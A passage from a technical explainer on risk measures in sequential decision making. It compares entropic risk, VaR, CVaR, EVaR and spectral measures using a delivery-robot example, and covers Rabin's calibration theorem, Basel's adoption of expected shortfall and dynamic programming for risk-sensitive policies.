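This arithmetic doesn't apply when one flaw can wreck all 1,000 robots at once. In that case, the fleet's score at β = 0.001 is about -995,000, compared with 80,200 for 1,000 independent trips.

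### The unit of reward

β is measured per point, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the designer divides every reward by 100, perhaps to keep the numbers small for a learning algorithm. Plan A then gives 1 or -10 points, and Plan B gives 0.8. With β still at 0.002, Plan A scores 0.889, barely below its average of 0.89, and the robot goes back to choosing the route through the yard, even though the physical outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before.

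Rescaling β fixes this. Baier and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by D and dividing β by D leaves the expected exponential utility unchanged, so here β should have become 0.2. The risk is that someone will forget to rescale β, or will copy its value from a paper whose rewards run from 0 to 1 into a system whose rewards are in dollars.

The same algebra explains why entropic risk doesn't scale in proportion to the stakes. Doubling every outcome of a gamble has the same effect on choices as doubling β, so the score of a doubled gamble is generally less than twice the original score. Measures such as CVaR do scale in proportion. Mathematicians require this of any measure they call coherent, so entropic risk isn't coherent. Sadana and colleagues treat this flexibility as an advantage, which is defensible because losing 10,000 points may well be more than ten times as bad as losing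 1,000.

### When losses have heavy tails

The exponential function grows so fast that the average in the formula may be infinite. Suppose the chance that a repair bill exceeds x falls as 1/x³, so doubling x makes exceeding it eight times less likely. The bill's mean and variance are finite, but exp(βx) outgrows any power of x, so E[exp(-βX)] is infinite and the score is minus infinity for every positive β. Two routes that both carry some chance of such a bill therefore both score minus infinity, even if the bill is a thousand times less likely on one of them.

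Exponential utility can also give infinite values for losses with thinner tails. Sadana and colleagues consider insurance claims that average 2.4 and follow a gamma distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially. The formula gives a premium of 2.7 at β = 1, 3.3 at β = 2 and 8.0 at β = 4, and the premium is infinite beyond about β = 4.17. For lognormal losses, which have finite moments of every order, it is infinite at any β above zero. Mu and colleagues pointed out in the 2021 draft of their paper that for any given β, some thick-tailed gamble with all its moments finite has an infinite score.

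Earlier work by three of the same economists found that a cleverer formula can't keep additivity and still handle such losses. If the score has to cover every gamble with finite moments, the plain mean is the only score that is additive and never falls when outcomes improve.

*Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) replaces the condition that better outcomes never lower the score with a requirement of risk aversion, meaning that the score never rises when a gamble becomes more spread out around the same mean. If all the gambles have finite variance and the score still values sure amounts at face value, the score must be the mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance. This formula can lower a gamble's score when one of its outcomes improves. If some gambles have a finite mean but infinite variance, the score must be the mean alone, because any positive penalty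 on variance would give those gambles a score of minus infinity, and Whitmeyer requires every score to be finite.

A Markov decision process with bounded rewards and a fixed number of steps never produces an infinite score, but the score can still depend heavily on the bound the designer chooses. Suppose the corridor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fire, which the designer enters as a return of -20,000. The corridor's average return falls by 0.02 points, but its score at β = 0.001 falls from 80 to about -6,200. If the designer had entered -30,000 instead, the score would have been about -16,200.

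As a rule of thumb, a loss with probability p starts to dominate the score once it exceeds ln(1/p)/β. For a one-in-a-million event with β = 0.001, that threshold is about 13,800 points. Above it, the score depends mostly on someone's guess about the worst possible outcome.

### Prizes that stop counting

Large gains have the opposite problem. The utility can never rise above zero, so beyond a certain size a bigger prize adds almost nothing. Consider an even chance of losing L points or gaining G, where refusing leaves the agent with 0. The agent accepts only if

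½ exp(βL) + ½ exp(-βG) ≤ 1

Once exp(βL) reaches 2, no value of G will do. The limit is L = (ln 2)/β, or 693 points at β = 0.001. The gain that the agent demands climbs steeply as the loss approaches it:

| Possible loss | Smallest acceptable gain at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.101 |
| 100 | 111 |
| 300 | 431 |
| 500 | 1,046 |
| 600 | 1,727 |
| 690 | 5,070 |
| 700 | none |

Baier and colleagues give an example with an infinite prize. One action gives a sure total of 6, while the other gives 2 or infinity with equal probability. With their settings, which correspond to β = ln 2, the gamble scores 3, just one point more than a sure 2 would.

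For a loss with probability p, the limit becomes ln(1/p)/β. At β = 0.005 and p = 0.01 this is 921 points, less than the 1,000 points lost in a wreck. So a robot with this β that could stay at the depot for 0 points would do so rather than risk the yard, even if the parcel were worth a billion points.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) that much of this follows from expected utility in general, not just from the exponential. He assumes only that utility increases with wealth and is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Someone with such a utility function who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

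A smaller bet, an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, illustrates the idea of the proof. Refusing it means that the next 11 dollars add no more utility than the last 10, so each of them is worth on average at most 10/11 as much. If the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the same ratio applies to each further block of 11 dollars. After 20 blocks, a dollar is worth at most about 3/20 of its original value, and after 80 blocks, or $880, at most about 1/2,000, so making a large prize even larger adds almost no utility.

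The argument also works if the person refuses the small bet only at some levels of wealth. Rabin considers a person who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while their wealth is below $350,000. Starting from $340,000, this person will still turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

Exponential utility always meets the condition about wealth, since wealth never affects the choice, and the limits are tighter. An agent just cautious enough to refuse the $100/$110 bet has a β of about 0.0009 per dollar and refuses any even chance of losing more than $763, however large the possible gain. Rabin also cites an example by Hansson, in which a person with constant absolute risk aversion is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing. This implies a β of about 0.069 per dollar, at which the person would take the $7 over a 38% chance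 of any prize, however large.

Likewise, if β is just large enough to make the robot take the corridor, giving up 9 points to avoid a 1% chance of a wreck, the robot will also refuse a gamble with equal chances of losing 690 points and gaining a billion.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises one reply to Rabin. Cox and Sadiraj argued that the problem arises for utility of total wealth but not for utility of income. If people measure each bet's gains and losses from zero, refusing a small bet today implies nothing about how they would value the same bet on top of a large win. The obvious objection is that measuring from zero each time already abandons the usual form of expected utility. The reply also doesn't help exponential utility, because adding wealth never changes an exponential agent's choices. Utility of wealth and utility of income therefore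 give the agent the same limit of 693 points.

Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses from one's current position more strongly than equal gains, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979. A loss-averse person can refuse one coin toss but accept a hundred, as Samuelson's colleague did. However, abandoning expected utility does not necessarily solve the problem. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop it.

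A machine can avoid this problem more simply. The theorem assumes that people dislike small bets and shows that a concave utility of wealth explains this badly, but a robot has no such dislike to explain. At β = 0.001 it accepts an even chance of losing 10 points or gaining 10.11, which is close to neutral, and it becomes cautious only when hundreds of points are at stake. If its returns all lie between -1,000 and 100, it doesn't matter how it would value a billion-point prize. The problem returns when one system has to handle both small and very large stakes. A β that gives sensible caution about thousands of points makes the system almost indifferent to risks of ten points, yet makes it refuse an even chance of losing a million points however large the possible gain.

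## Choosing between exponential utility and other risk measures

Exponential utility has two drawbacks for a designer. Its β depends on the unit of reward, and a single guess about the worst possible outcome can dominate the score. Other risk measures avoid one or both of these problems but ignore things that exponential utility takes into account. For the same trip through the yard, these measures give scores ranging from 100 points down to -1,000.

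### One route, eight numbers

In this table, ρ_β(X) is the entropic risk from the previous section, and the tail is the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Measure | Formula | Plan A | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] | 89 | Yard |
| Standard deviation | √E[(X - E[X])²] | 109 | Corridor |
| Probability of a loss | P(X < 0) | 1% | Corridor |
| 5% VaR | largest c with P(X < c) ≤ 0.05 | 100 | Yard |
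| Entropic risk, β = 0.002 | ρ_β(X) | 61.4 | Corridor |
| 5% CVaR | average of the u-level VaR for u from 0 to 0.05 | -120 | Corridor |
| 5% EVaR | max over β > 0 of [ρ_β(X) - ln(1/0.05)/β] | about -744 | Corridor |
| Worst case | smallest possible return | -1,000 | Corridor |

The corridor has a standard deviation of 0 and a loss probability of 0, and lower is better for both. It scores 80 on all the other measures.

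The worst 5% of yard trips consists of the 1% that end in a wreck and another 4% that go well, so the CVaR is (0.01 × (-1,000) + 0.04 × 100)/0.05 = -120. Programmers often compute CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR, but Föllmer and Weber derive that shortcut only for continuous distributions. For Plan A, every return is at or below 100, so the shortcut gives 89. Counting only returns strictly below 100 gives -1,000. A version that works for any distribution is

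CVaR = max over z of [ z - E[max(z - X, 0)]/α ]

With z = 100, the average shortfall is 11 points, and 100 - 11/0.05 is again -120.

The scores differ so much because the measures give the wreck very different weights. Plan A's average is 100 minus 1,100 times the probability of a wreck, so each score between 100 and -1,000 equals the average at some wreck probability. The mean uses the true probability, 1%. The equivalent probability is 0% for VaR, 3.5% for entropic risk at β = 0.002, 20% for CVaR, 77% for EVaR and 100% for the worst case. CVaR stops at 20% because it can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most 1/α, which is 20 here.

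### What each measure leaves out

Like the variance penalty, a penalty on the standard deviation can lower an option's score when its outcomes improve. If the score is the mean minus c standard deviations, the robot switches to the corridor once c exceeds 0.082.

The probability of a loss does not measure its size. In 1868, K. F. W. Hattendorff gave actuaries a partial remedy by proposing the average loss, with gains counted as zero. Plan A's average loss is 10 points, the same as that of a certain loss of 10 points.

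VaR has the same flaw, which is more dangerous here because VaR looks like a cautious score. Plan A's 5% VaR would still be 100 if a wreck lost a billion points, so a robot that maximised VaR would be more reckless than one that maximised the average. VaR is also unstable near its threshold. If the estimated chance of a wreck rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, the VaR would fall from 100 to -1,000.

CVaR accounts for the size of the disaster, but it is risk-neutral within the tail because it averages the outcomes there. Suppose the yard had a 0.1% chance of returning -10,900 instead of a 1% chance of returning -1,000. The mean would still be 89 and the CVaR -120, but EVaR would fall to about -5,770, and entropic risk at β = 0.001 would fall from 80 to about -4,000.

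This can be an advantage when the value assigned to the worst outcome is mostly a guess. The one-in-a-million corridor fire, entered as -20,000, lowered the corridor's entropic score at β = 0.001 from 80 to -6,200, but it lowers the 5% CVaR only to 79.6. Someone who trusts the -20,000 estimate may find that change too small.

CVaR also depends only on outcomes in the tail. A robot that maximised 5% CVaR would choose a corridor that lost 119 points every time over a yard that earns 89 on average. Few owners want that, so a weighted average of the mean and CVaR is often more sensible. In the original choice between the corridor and the yard, a weight of about 4.3% on CVaR, with the rest on the mean, is enough to make the robot choose the corridor.

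The worst case does not account for probability. Once the model includes a fire in the corridor, the corridor's worst case is -20,000, so the robot goes back to the yard.

### The four axioms of coherence

Artzner and colleagues tried to settle which measures are sound by stating what any sound measure should do. Turned round so that a higher score is better, their four axioms are:

- Monotonicity: a plan that does at least as well in every situation never gets a lower score.
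- Sure amounts: adding a certain c points to every outcome adds c to the score.
- Scaling: multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Merging: two plans held together score at least the sum of their separate scores.

A measure that meets all four is coherent.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Sure amounts | Scaling | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
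| Mean minus c × standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus c × variance | no | yes | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no |

VaR fails the merging axiom even for independent positions. Suppose each of two positions gains 10 points with probability 0.96 and loses 100 with probability 0.04. Each passes a test that allows a 5% chance of loss, and each has a 5% VaR of 10. Together they lose money if either one loses, and the probability of that is 1 - 0.96² = 7.84%. The pair therefore fails the test, and its VaR is -90, whereas the separate VaRs add up to 20.

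The pair fails the test even at half the size, because holding half of each position still loses money 7.84% of the time. The test therefore passes someone who stakes everything on one position and fails someone who spreads the same stake over two. An operator can also abuse it by splitting a fleet that fails into parts that pass. CVaR handles this case correctly. Each position has a 5% CVaR of -78, and the pair scores -93.5, far better than the -156 the two would total separately.

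VaR behaves well when returns are normally distributed, because it then equals the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. Treating Plan A's returns as normal would give a 5% VaR of -91, which happens to look prudent but poorly reflects the actual returns.

### Whether scaling matters for a machine

Entropic risk fails both the scaling axiom and the merging axiom because doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling β. For example, two robots with a shared flaw together face Plan A's gamble at double size. At β = 0.001, the doubled gamble scores 123, while the robots' separate scores add up to 160.

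Entropic risk does satisfy convexity, a weaker condition than coherence. Convexity requires an equal mix of two plans to score at least as well as the average of their separate scores, so it still rewards spreading a fixed stake. Föllmer and Weber prefer convexity to coherence. They call coherence's scaling axiom "questionable" in finance because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size.

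For example, take a gamble that wins 1 point with probability 99.9% and loses 1 otherwise. Its 5% CVaR is 0.96, so an agent that maximises CVaR accepts it. The agent also accepts the gamble with stakes a million times larger, even if its owner has only 10,000 points to lose. An exponential-utility agent with β = 0.001 accepts the small gamble and refuses the large one.

For a machine, the value of the scaling axiom depends on whether the reward scale means anything. If a programmer chose the scale for convenience, the axiom is valuable, because α has no unit and dividing all rewards by 100 can't change which plan the machine chooses. If the points are dollars and the owner has a fixed amount to lose, a measure that ignores scale leaves out something important. The axiom makes little difference when all the stakes are similar in size, since a designer can tune either kind of measure to give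 the same choices.

### EVaR and Chernoff's bound

EVaR, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2011, combines exponential utility with a tail level that has no unit. It comes from Chernoff's bound, a standard way of limiting the probability of an extreme result:

1. For any β > 0, the return X is at or below c exactly when exp(-βX) is at or above exp(-βc).
2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level k with probability at most its average divided by k. So P(X ≤ c) ≤ exp(βc) × E[exp(-βX)].
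3. Set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for c. This gives c = ρ_β(X) - ln(1/α)/β.

The return is therefore at or below this c with probability at most α. Each β gives such a floor, and EVaR is the highest of them. For Plan A with α = 5%, the floor is -2,916 at β = 0.001, -1,436 at 0.002, -746 at 0.005 and -839 at 0.01. The EVaR is about -744, reached at β ≈ 0.0053.

The designer thus chooses only α, and β is optimized as part of the calculation. Dividing all rewards by 100 makes the best β 100 times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged, which is why EVaR satisfies the scaling axiom.

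EVaR is never higher than CVaR. Each is the lowest average return that can result from changing the probabilities within a limit. For CVaR, no probability may grow by a factor of more than 1/α. For EVaR, the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, may be at most ln(1/α). KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of those factors, so any change within CVaR's limit is also within EVaR's.

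The floor can be very loose. The true chance that Plan A returns -744 or less is 1%, not 5%. EVaR is therefore far more cautious than CVaR at the same α. The robot takes the corridor under CVaR when α is below 55%, and under EVaR when α is below about 99.7%. Like exponential utility, EVaR can be minus infinity when losses have heavy tails, while CVaR only needs the average loss to be finite.

EVaR takes little computation for a sum of independent parts, because the parts' entropic risks add. With 100 independent parts that can each take ten values, EVaR needs about 1,000 terms for each β tried, while an exact CVaR may involve up to 10^100 combinations. In practice, most people would estimate the CVaR by simulation.

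### Weighting outcomes by rank

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure can change the weights more gradually. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best and takes a weighted average in which the weights never increase as the outcomes improve. Every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The mixture of mean and CVaR above is one example, because the mean is CVaR at α = 100%.

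Another way to describe the same family uses a distortion function g, which replaces the probability p of the worst outcomes with g(p). For Plan A the score is

100 - 1,100 × g(0.01)

The mean has g(p) = p, and CVaR has g(p) = p/α up to a maximum of 1. For VaR, g is 0 up to α and then jumps to 1. A measure of this kind is coherent only if g is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as p grows. VaR is not coherent because the jump makes its g non-concave.

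Föllmer and Weber describe a distortion that is easy to explain to an owner, g(p) = 1 - (1 - p)^n. The score is then the average result of the worst of n independent trips. Plan A scores 78.1 with n = 2 and -5.2 with n = 10. Buchak's theory also gave 78.1 with r(p) = p², because her formula applies a distortion to utilities in the same way that these measures apply it to points.

The weight of an outcome depends on its size under exponential utility, but only on its rank under a spectral measure. As a result, entropic risks add up for independent gambles, while spectral scores add up for gambles that rise and fall together. A thousand robots with the same flaw therefore have a 5% CVaR of exactly 1,000 × (-120) = -120,000. A thousand independent trips have a CVaR of about 81,300, because the worst 5% of such totals contain only about 17 wrecks on average. This exceeds the corridor's 80,000,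 so an owner who applies 5% CVaR to the total chooses the yard, even though the same measure rejects it for a single trip. Under exponential utility at β = 0.002, the owner would reject the yard for both the single trip and the thousand independent trips.

### Coin tosses and forecasts

CVaR can value a random choice between two plans below either plan, an odd property that the four axioms don't rule out. Plan C returns 0 for certain. Plan D returns 10 with probability 0.99 and -40 with probability 0.01. Both have a 5% CVaR of 0. If a fair coin decides between them, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of a 0.5% chance of -40 and a 4.5% chance of 0, so the CVaR is -4. The agent would give up as much as 4 points to avoid the toss, although it values the plan at 0 whichever way the coin lands.

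Exponential utility can't do this, because it obeys the independence axiom. If two plans have the same entropic risk, any random choice between them has that risk too. Föllmer and Weber report that, under mild conditions, the only measures that treat such mixtures consistently are those that accept a plan when its average utility is above a threshold.

A risk measure is elicitable if some penalty for forecasting errors is lowest, on average, for the person who reports the measure's true value. This property affects how easily an outsider can check a forecast. The mean is elicitable through squared error. VaR is elicitable for well-behaved distributions, but CVaR is not. Tilmann Gneiting argued in 2011 that elicitability matters greatly for backtesting, which compares past forecasts with what happened. Acerbi and Szekely disagreed in 2014, so the lack of elicitability alone isn't a reason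 to reject CVaR.

The expectile is an alternative that is both coherent and elicitable. It is the return e at which the average surplus above e equals the average shortfall below e, with shortfalls given more weight. If shortfalls get 19 times the weight of surpluses, Plan A scores -77. The expectile is harder to explain than "the average of the worst 5%", which may be why it is less familiar.

VaR still has defenders because changing a few extreme records hardly moves it. In 2014, Kou and Peng proposed returning to it for this reason. The argument seems weak for safety work, where the few extreme records are usually the ones that matter.

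### The banks' move from VaR to expected shortfall

Banking regulators have had to choose a risk measure to set how much capital banks must hold against losses on the bonds, shares and currencies they trade. They call CVaR "expected shortfall" and quote confidence levels, so their 97.5% corresponds to α = 2.5%. After large trading losses in 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced interim rules in July 2009 and began a longer reform.

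In May 2012 the Basel Committee proposed moving from VaR to expected shortfall as a measure that "better captures 'tail risk'", according to a summary on beSpacific. The Committee gave much the same reason when it issued the revised framework in January 2016 (Basel Committee, 2016). According to AnalystPrep's study guide *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, the change was from 99% VaR over ten days to 97.5% expected shortfall.

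For normally distributed returns, 99% VaR and 97.5% expected shortfall are almost the same, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean. They can differ much more when losses are rare and large. Raising Plan A's chance of a wreck from 0.9% to 1.1% would move its 99% VaR from 100 to -1,000, but its 97.5% expected shortfall only from -296 to -384.

The regulators added other requirements to the new formula. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the most severe 12 months for their portfolio in a record going back at least to 2007. If a bank lacks the data to model a risk, it must use a stress scenario. If its supervisor accepts no scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss. Under the same rules, banks still use VaR for the risk that a borrower defaults.

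Adoption has been slow. The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) set a start date of 1 January 2022, which the Committee later moved to 2023. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* gives 1 January 2027 as the European date, with three years of temporary relief. In the United States, the change was still a proposal in March 2026, according to Orrick (2026).

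Under the new rules, a bank can still avoid modelling its own expected shortfall by using a standardised formula. UBS and Bank of Montreal both did so, according to Wood (2026) in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that Europe's relief had done little to encourage banks to use internal models. The new rules are good evidence that regulators came to find VaR inadequate, but they don't yet show that expected shortfall prevents failures, since many banks have barely used it for this purpose.

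### Matching the measure to the decision

If there is a hard floor, such as a cash reserve the owner must not exhaust, the natural approach is to limit the probability of falling below it and maximise the average among the plans that pass. A 0.1% limit on the probability of returns below -500 rules out the yard. This limit uses VaR as a constraint, so a second measure such as CVaR is needed if the size of the shortfall also matters. When the exact distribution is too hard to compute, an EVaR above the floor proves that a plan meets the limit, though this test may also reject plans that are safe enough. The worst case is a suitable measure only when the model's list of outcomes is short and credible, because almost every real action has a tiny probability of disaster.

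For an insurable loss, the owner should start with the price of insurance. If a policy that fully covers the wreck costs 15 points a trip, the insured yard gives a certain 85 points, which is better than the corridor. At any premium above 20, the corridor is better. Entropic risk helps the owner decide whether to insure at all. At β = 0.001, cover is worth up to 19.8 points a trip. The entropic calculation does not work for losses with heavy tails, so CVaR, which Swiss insurance regulation already uses in its solvency test, is the safer choice for them.

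A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and its readers may include regulators, insurers and people who live nearby. CVaR is probably the best headline number here, because readers can understand "the worst 5% of trips average -120 points" without knowing utility theory. The document should also give the probability and size of the disaster, since many different tails produce the same average. It should state the uncertainty in the CVaR estimate too, because with 1,000 recorded trips the standard error for Plan A is about 69 points, so the estimate could easily come out at -50 or -190.

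Exponential utility is generally the best choice for a long sequence of decisions, because a planner can compute it one step at a time and it handles mixtures without creating the coin-toss problem. The main exception is a long run of small, independent gambles whose losses the owner can tolerate. A planner using exponential utility keeps refusing these gambles even when they are almost certain to produce a net gain together, so the plain average or the CVaR of the total is more reasonable.

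## Computing a cautious policy when the probabilities are known

So far the robot has made a single choice at the depot. Most automated systems make many choices and learn something between them, so a planner must find a whole policy. Listing every candidate is impractical, because twenty choices between two routes give about a million fixed sequences, and far more policies if later choices can depend on earlier events. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

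### Working back from the last decision

Suppose the yard has a blind crossing three-quarters of the way through. A forklift is working there on 25% of trips, and the robot detects it on arrival. If the robot drives on with a forklift there, the forklift hits it 4% of the time. Without a forklift the crossing is safe, so a robot that always drives on still has a 1% overall chance of a wreck. The robot can also turn round. By then it has been in the yard for 15 minutes, and it needs 15 more to get out and 40 for the corridor, so its return is 120 - 70 = 50 points.

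A risk-neutral planner works out the last decision before the first:

1. At the crossing with a forklift present, driving on averages 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × (-1,000) = 56. Turning round gives 50, so the robot should drive on.
2. At the depot, the yard averages 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 56 = 89. The corridor gives 80, so the robot should enter the yard.

The planner keeps only the number 56 from the first step and never compares complete plans.

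Exponential utility allows the same procedure with multiplication in place of addition, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Let v(s) be the smallest average of exp(-β × remaining return) that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

v(s) = min over actions a of [ exp(-βr(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

with v = 1 at the end, where there is nothing left to earn. The planner minimises because v is the utility without its minus sign. To turn v back into points, it calculates -(1/β) ln v(s).

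The robot's calculation is simplest if we count all the points at the end of the trip. With β = 0.002, a clean delivery through the yard then has v = exp(-0.2) = 0.819, and a wreck has v = exp(2) = 7.389.

1. At the crossing with a forklift present, driving on gives 0.96 × 0.819 + 0.04 × 7.389 = 1.082, which is worth -39 points. Turning round gives exp(-0.1) = 0.905, which is worth 50, so the robot should turn round.
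2. At the depot, the yard gives 0.75 × 0.819 + 0.25 × 0.905 = 0.840, which is worth 87 points. The corridor gives 0.852, which is worth 80, so the robot should enter the yard.

The cautious robot therefore uses the yard after all, but turns round if it meets a forklift. This policy averages 87.5 points, 1.5 less than the risk-neutral policy, whereas always taking the corridor averages 9 less. A planner that considers the intermediate decisions, instead of just choosing between two complete routes, can find hedges like this one that lower the average score only slightly.

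For each value of β, the amount of computation grows with the number of steps, the number of actions and the square of the number of states, according to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025). Planning for the plain average requires the same order of computation.

The multiplications can overflow, though. Standard double-precision numbers can't hold exp(710), so at β = 0.005 a loss of about 142,000 points breaks the calculation. The usual remedy is to store scores in points and use the equivalent formula

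V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) - (1/β) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(-βV(s′)) ]

taking the largest exponent out of the sum before computing the exponentials.

### A process that may never end

The choice between a sure 6 and an even chance of 2 or infinity, which Baier and colleagues used to illustrate entropic risk, also shows how the recursion copes with endless rewards. The agent earns 2 in the starting state. The safe action leads to a state that earns 4 and then to the end. The risky action leads with equal probability to the end or to a state that earns 2 at every step for ever. With β = 1 and powers of 2 in place of powers of e, the values are:

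- At the end, v = 1.
- In the endless state, v = 2⁻² × v, which only v = 0 satisfies.
- In the state that earns 4, v = 2⁻⁴ × 1 = 1/16.
- In the starting state, the safe action gives 2⁻² × 1/16 = 1/64, and the risky one gives 2⁻² × (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 1/8.

Taking -log₂ of 1/64 and 1/8 gives scores of 6 and 3, so the agent chooses the safe option. An agent that maximised the average would choose the risky one, because half of infinity is still infinite.

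The planner has to set the value at the end by hand. The equation there is v = v, which is true of any number, and doubling every v in the list gives another solution. For rewards that are never negative, Baier and colleagues set v to 1 wherever the agent can earn nothing more and to 0 wherever it can be certain of an infinite total. The answer is then the smallest solution of the remaining equations.

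Baier and colleagues also interpreted v as a probability. If each reward r carries a chance of 1 - 2^(-βr) that the process stops immediately, v is the probability of reaching the end. The cautious agent tries to minimise this probability, which is 1/64 on the safe path and 1/8 on the risky one. They then used known results about reaching a target to show that one fixed action in each state is enough, so the agent doesn't need to randomise or remember the past.

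### Why CVaR needs a memory

Under exponential utility, points already collected are a sure amount, so they don't change which action is best. With a fixed number of steps, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, but not on earlier losses.

CVaR behaves differently. Suppose that on 5% of mornings the robot needs a repair costing 500 points. It then makes one trip, by the corridor or by the original yard with no chance to turn round. The owner wants the highest 5% CVaR for the day's total, and there are four policies:

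| Route after a repair | Route after no repair | 5% CVaR of the day's total |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Corridor | -420 |
| Yard | Corridor | -411 |
| Corridor | Yard | -530 |
| Yard | Yard | -525 |

The policy with the best CVaR gambles on the yard only after a repair. Repair days make up exactly the worst 5%, and CVaR is risk-neutral within that tail, so the yard's average of 89 beats the corridor's 80. Baier and colleagues describe this general pattern, in which policies that maximise CVaR ignore risk completely once enough has gone wrong. With exponential utility at β = 0.002, the robot takes the corridor whether or not it needed a repair.

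The example also shows that CVaR is not time-consistent. A measure is time-consistent if a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when its later steps arrive. If the owner recalculates the 5% CVaR after a repair, the corridor scores -420 and the yard scores -620, so she now prefers the corridor, although her plan prescribed the yard. Keeping to the plan means driving dangerously on a bad day because of a calculation made at the start of it. Recalculating leads to the first policy in the table, which scored worse at the start. Buchak's resolute and sophisticated agents faced much the same dilemma.

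Remembering one repair is easy, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a robot gains or misses 1 point at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, there are over a billion possible totals after 30 steps, and the best action may depend on which one it has. This is why Baier and colleagues say that maximising CVaR, VaR or a variance-penalised average can require exponential memory. If rewards can be positive or negative whole numbers, deciding whether any policy reaches a given CVaR is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, a question about number sequences that had been open for decades when they wrote in 2023.

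### Why only exponential utility works

The proof by Marthe and colleagues that dynamic programming can optimise only the average and exponential utility starts from what a planner knows when it works backwards. At each state it has the distribution of future returns from each possible next state, and it must choose an action without looking at the rest of the problem. For that choice to be right in every MDP, the score needs two properties:

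- Independence: this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about adding the same third possibility to two gambles. Without it, the best action in one state could depend on what might have happened in another.
- Translation: adding the same sure amount to two distributions must not reverse their order. Otherwise the best action could depend on the rewards already collected.

CVaR has the translation property but lacks independence. For example, the corridor has the higher 5% CVaR after a repair, but the yard becomes the better choice when the 95% of days without a repair are included.

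If a continuous score satisfies independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies again, so the score must rank gambles by their average utility. Adding the translation property leaves only linear and exponential utilities. "Continuous" here means that moving a small amount of probability a short distance changes the score only slightly. VaR isn't continuous in this sense, but it would be ruled out anyway because it lacks independence.

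Under the theorem's conditions (a fixed number of steps and no discounting), storing the whole distribution of returns at each state doesn't help, because the planner still discards all but one action there. Evaluating a fixed policy is much easier than finding the best one. A planner can compute a given policy's variance by working backwards with the mean and mean square of the return, but it can't use the same recursion to find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance.

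Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer had reached a similar conclusion in finance in 2009, without any mention of actions or policies. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, restate and extend their theorem. It concerns scores that never fall when outcomes improve and that rise by c when every outcome rises by c. Such a score must be entropic if it meets three further conditions:

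- Any possible loss, however unlikely, lowers the score of a position that otherwise pays nothing.
- Replacing a gamble with the score it will have tomorrow doesn't change its score today.
- Today's score depends only on the probabilities of the final returns, and not on when anyone learns the result.

Here β may also be negative, zero or infinite. The original proof needed infinitely many periods, but Beiglböck and colleagues showed that two are enough, provided each period adds new randomness that can take a continuous range of values. They also didn't need to assume that the score rewards diversification.

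### Scoring one step at a time

The condition about *when* people learn the result is the easiest of the three to give up. Without it, a designer can nest almost any measure, which means applying it at each step to the scores for the next step. A nested CVaR is time-consistent by construction and easy to optimize with dynamic programming. Nested measures are also called "recursive" or "dynamic", while a "static" measure scores the total return once, from the start.

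However, nesting can change the answer a lot. Suppose the robot at the blind crossing can detect the forklift but can't turn round. Its returns have exactly the distribution of Plan A, so the static 5% CVaR is -120. The nested calculation starts at the crossing, where the 5% CVaR with a forklift present is (0.04 × (-1,000) + 0.01 × 100)/0.05 = -780. A forklift is there on 25% of trips, so the worst 5% of outcomes at the first step all score -780, and the nested CVaR of the yard is therefore also -780. The sighting lowers the score by 660 points even though the robot can't act on it. Entropic risk at β = 0.002 is 61.4 with or without the sighting.

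Beiglböck and colleagues think measures that account for timing have a legitimate use, because learning the result early differs from learning it late. An owner who must hold reserves at every moment might agree. But Marthe, Bounan and colleagues warn that optimising a nested measure doesn't optimise the static measure it is built from, and that the nested measure is usually a poor approximation of the static one. A designer who optimises a nested CVaR should therefore not tell a regulator that the policy maximises the average of the worst 5% of runs.

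### A shortcut for CVaR that failed

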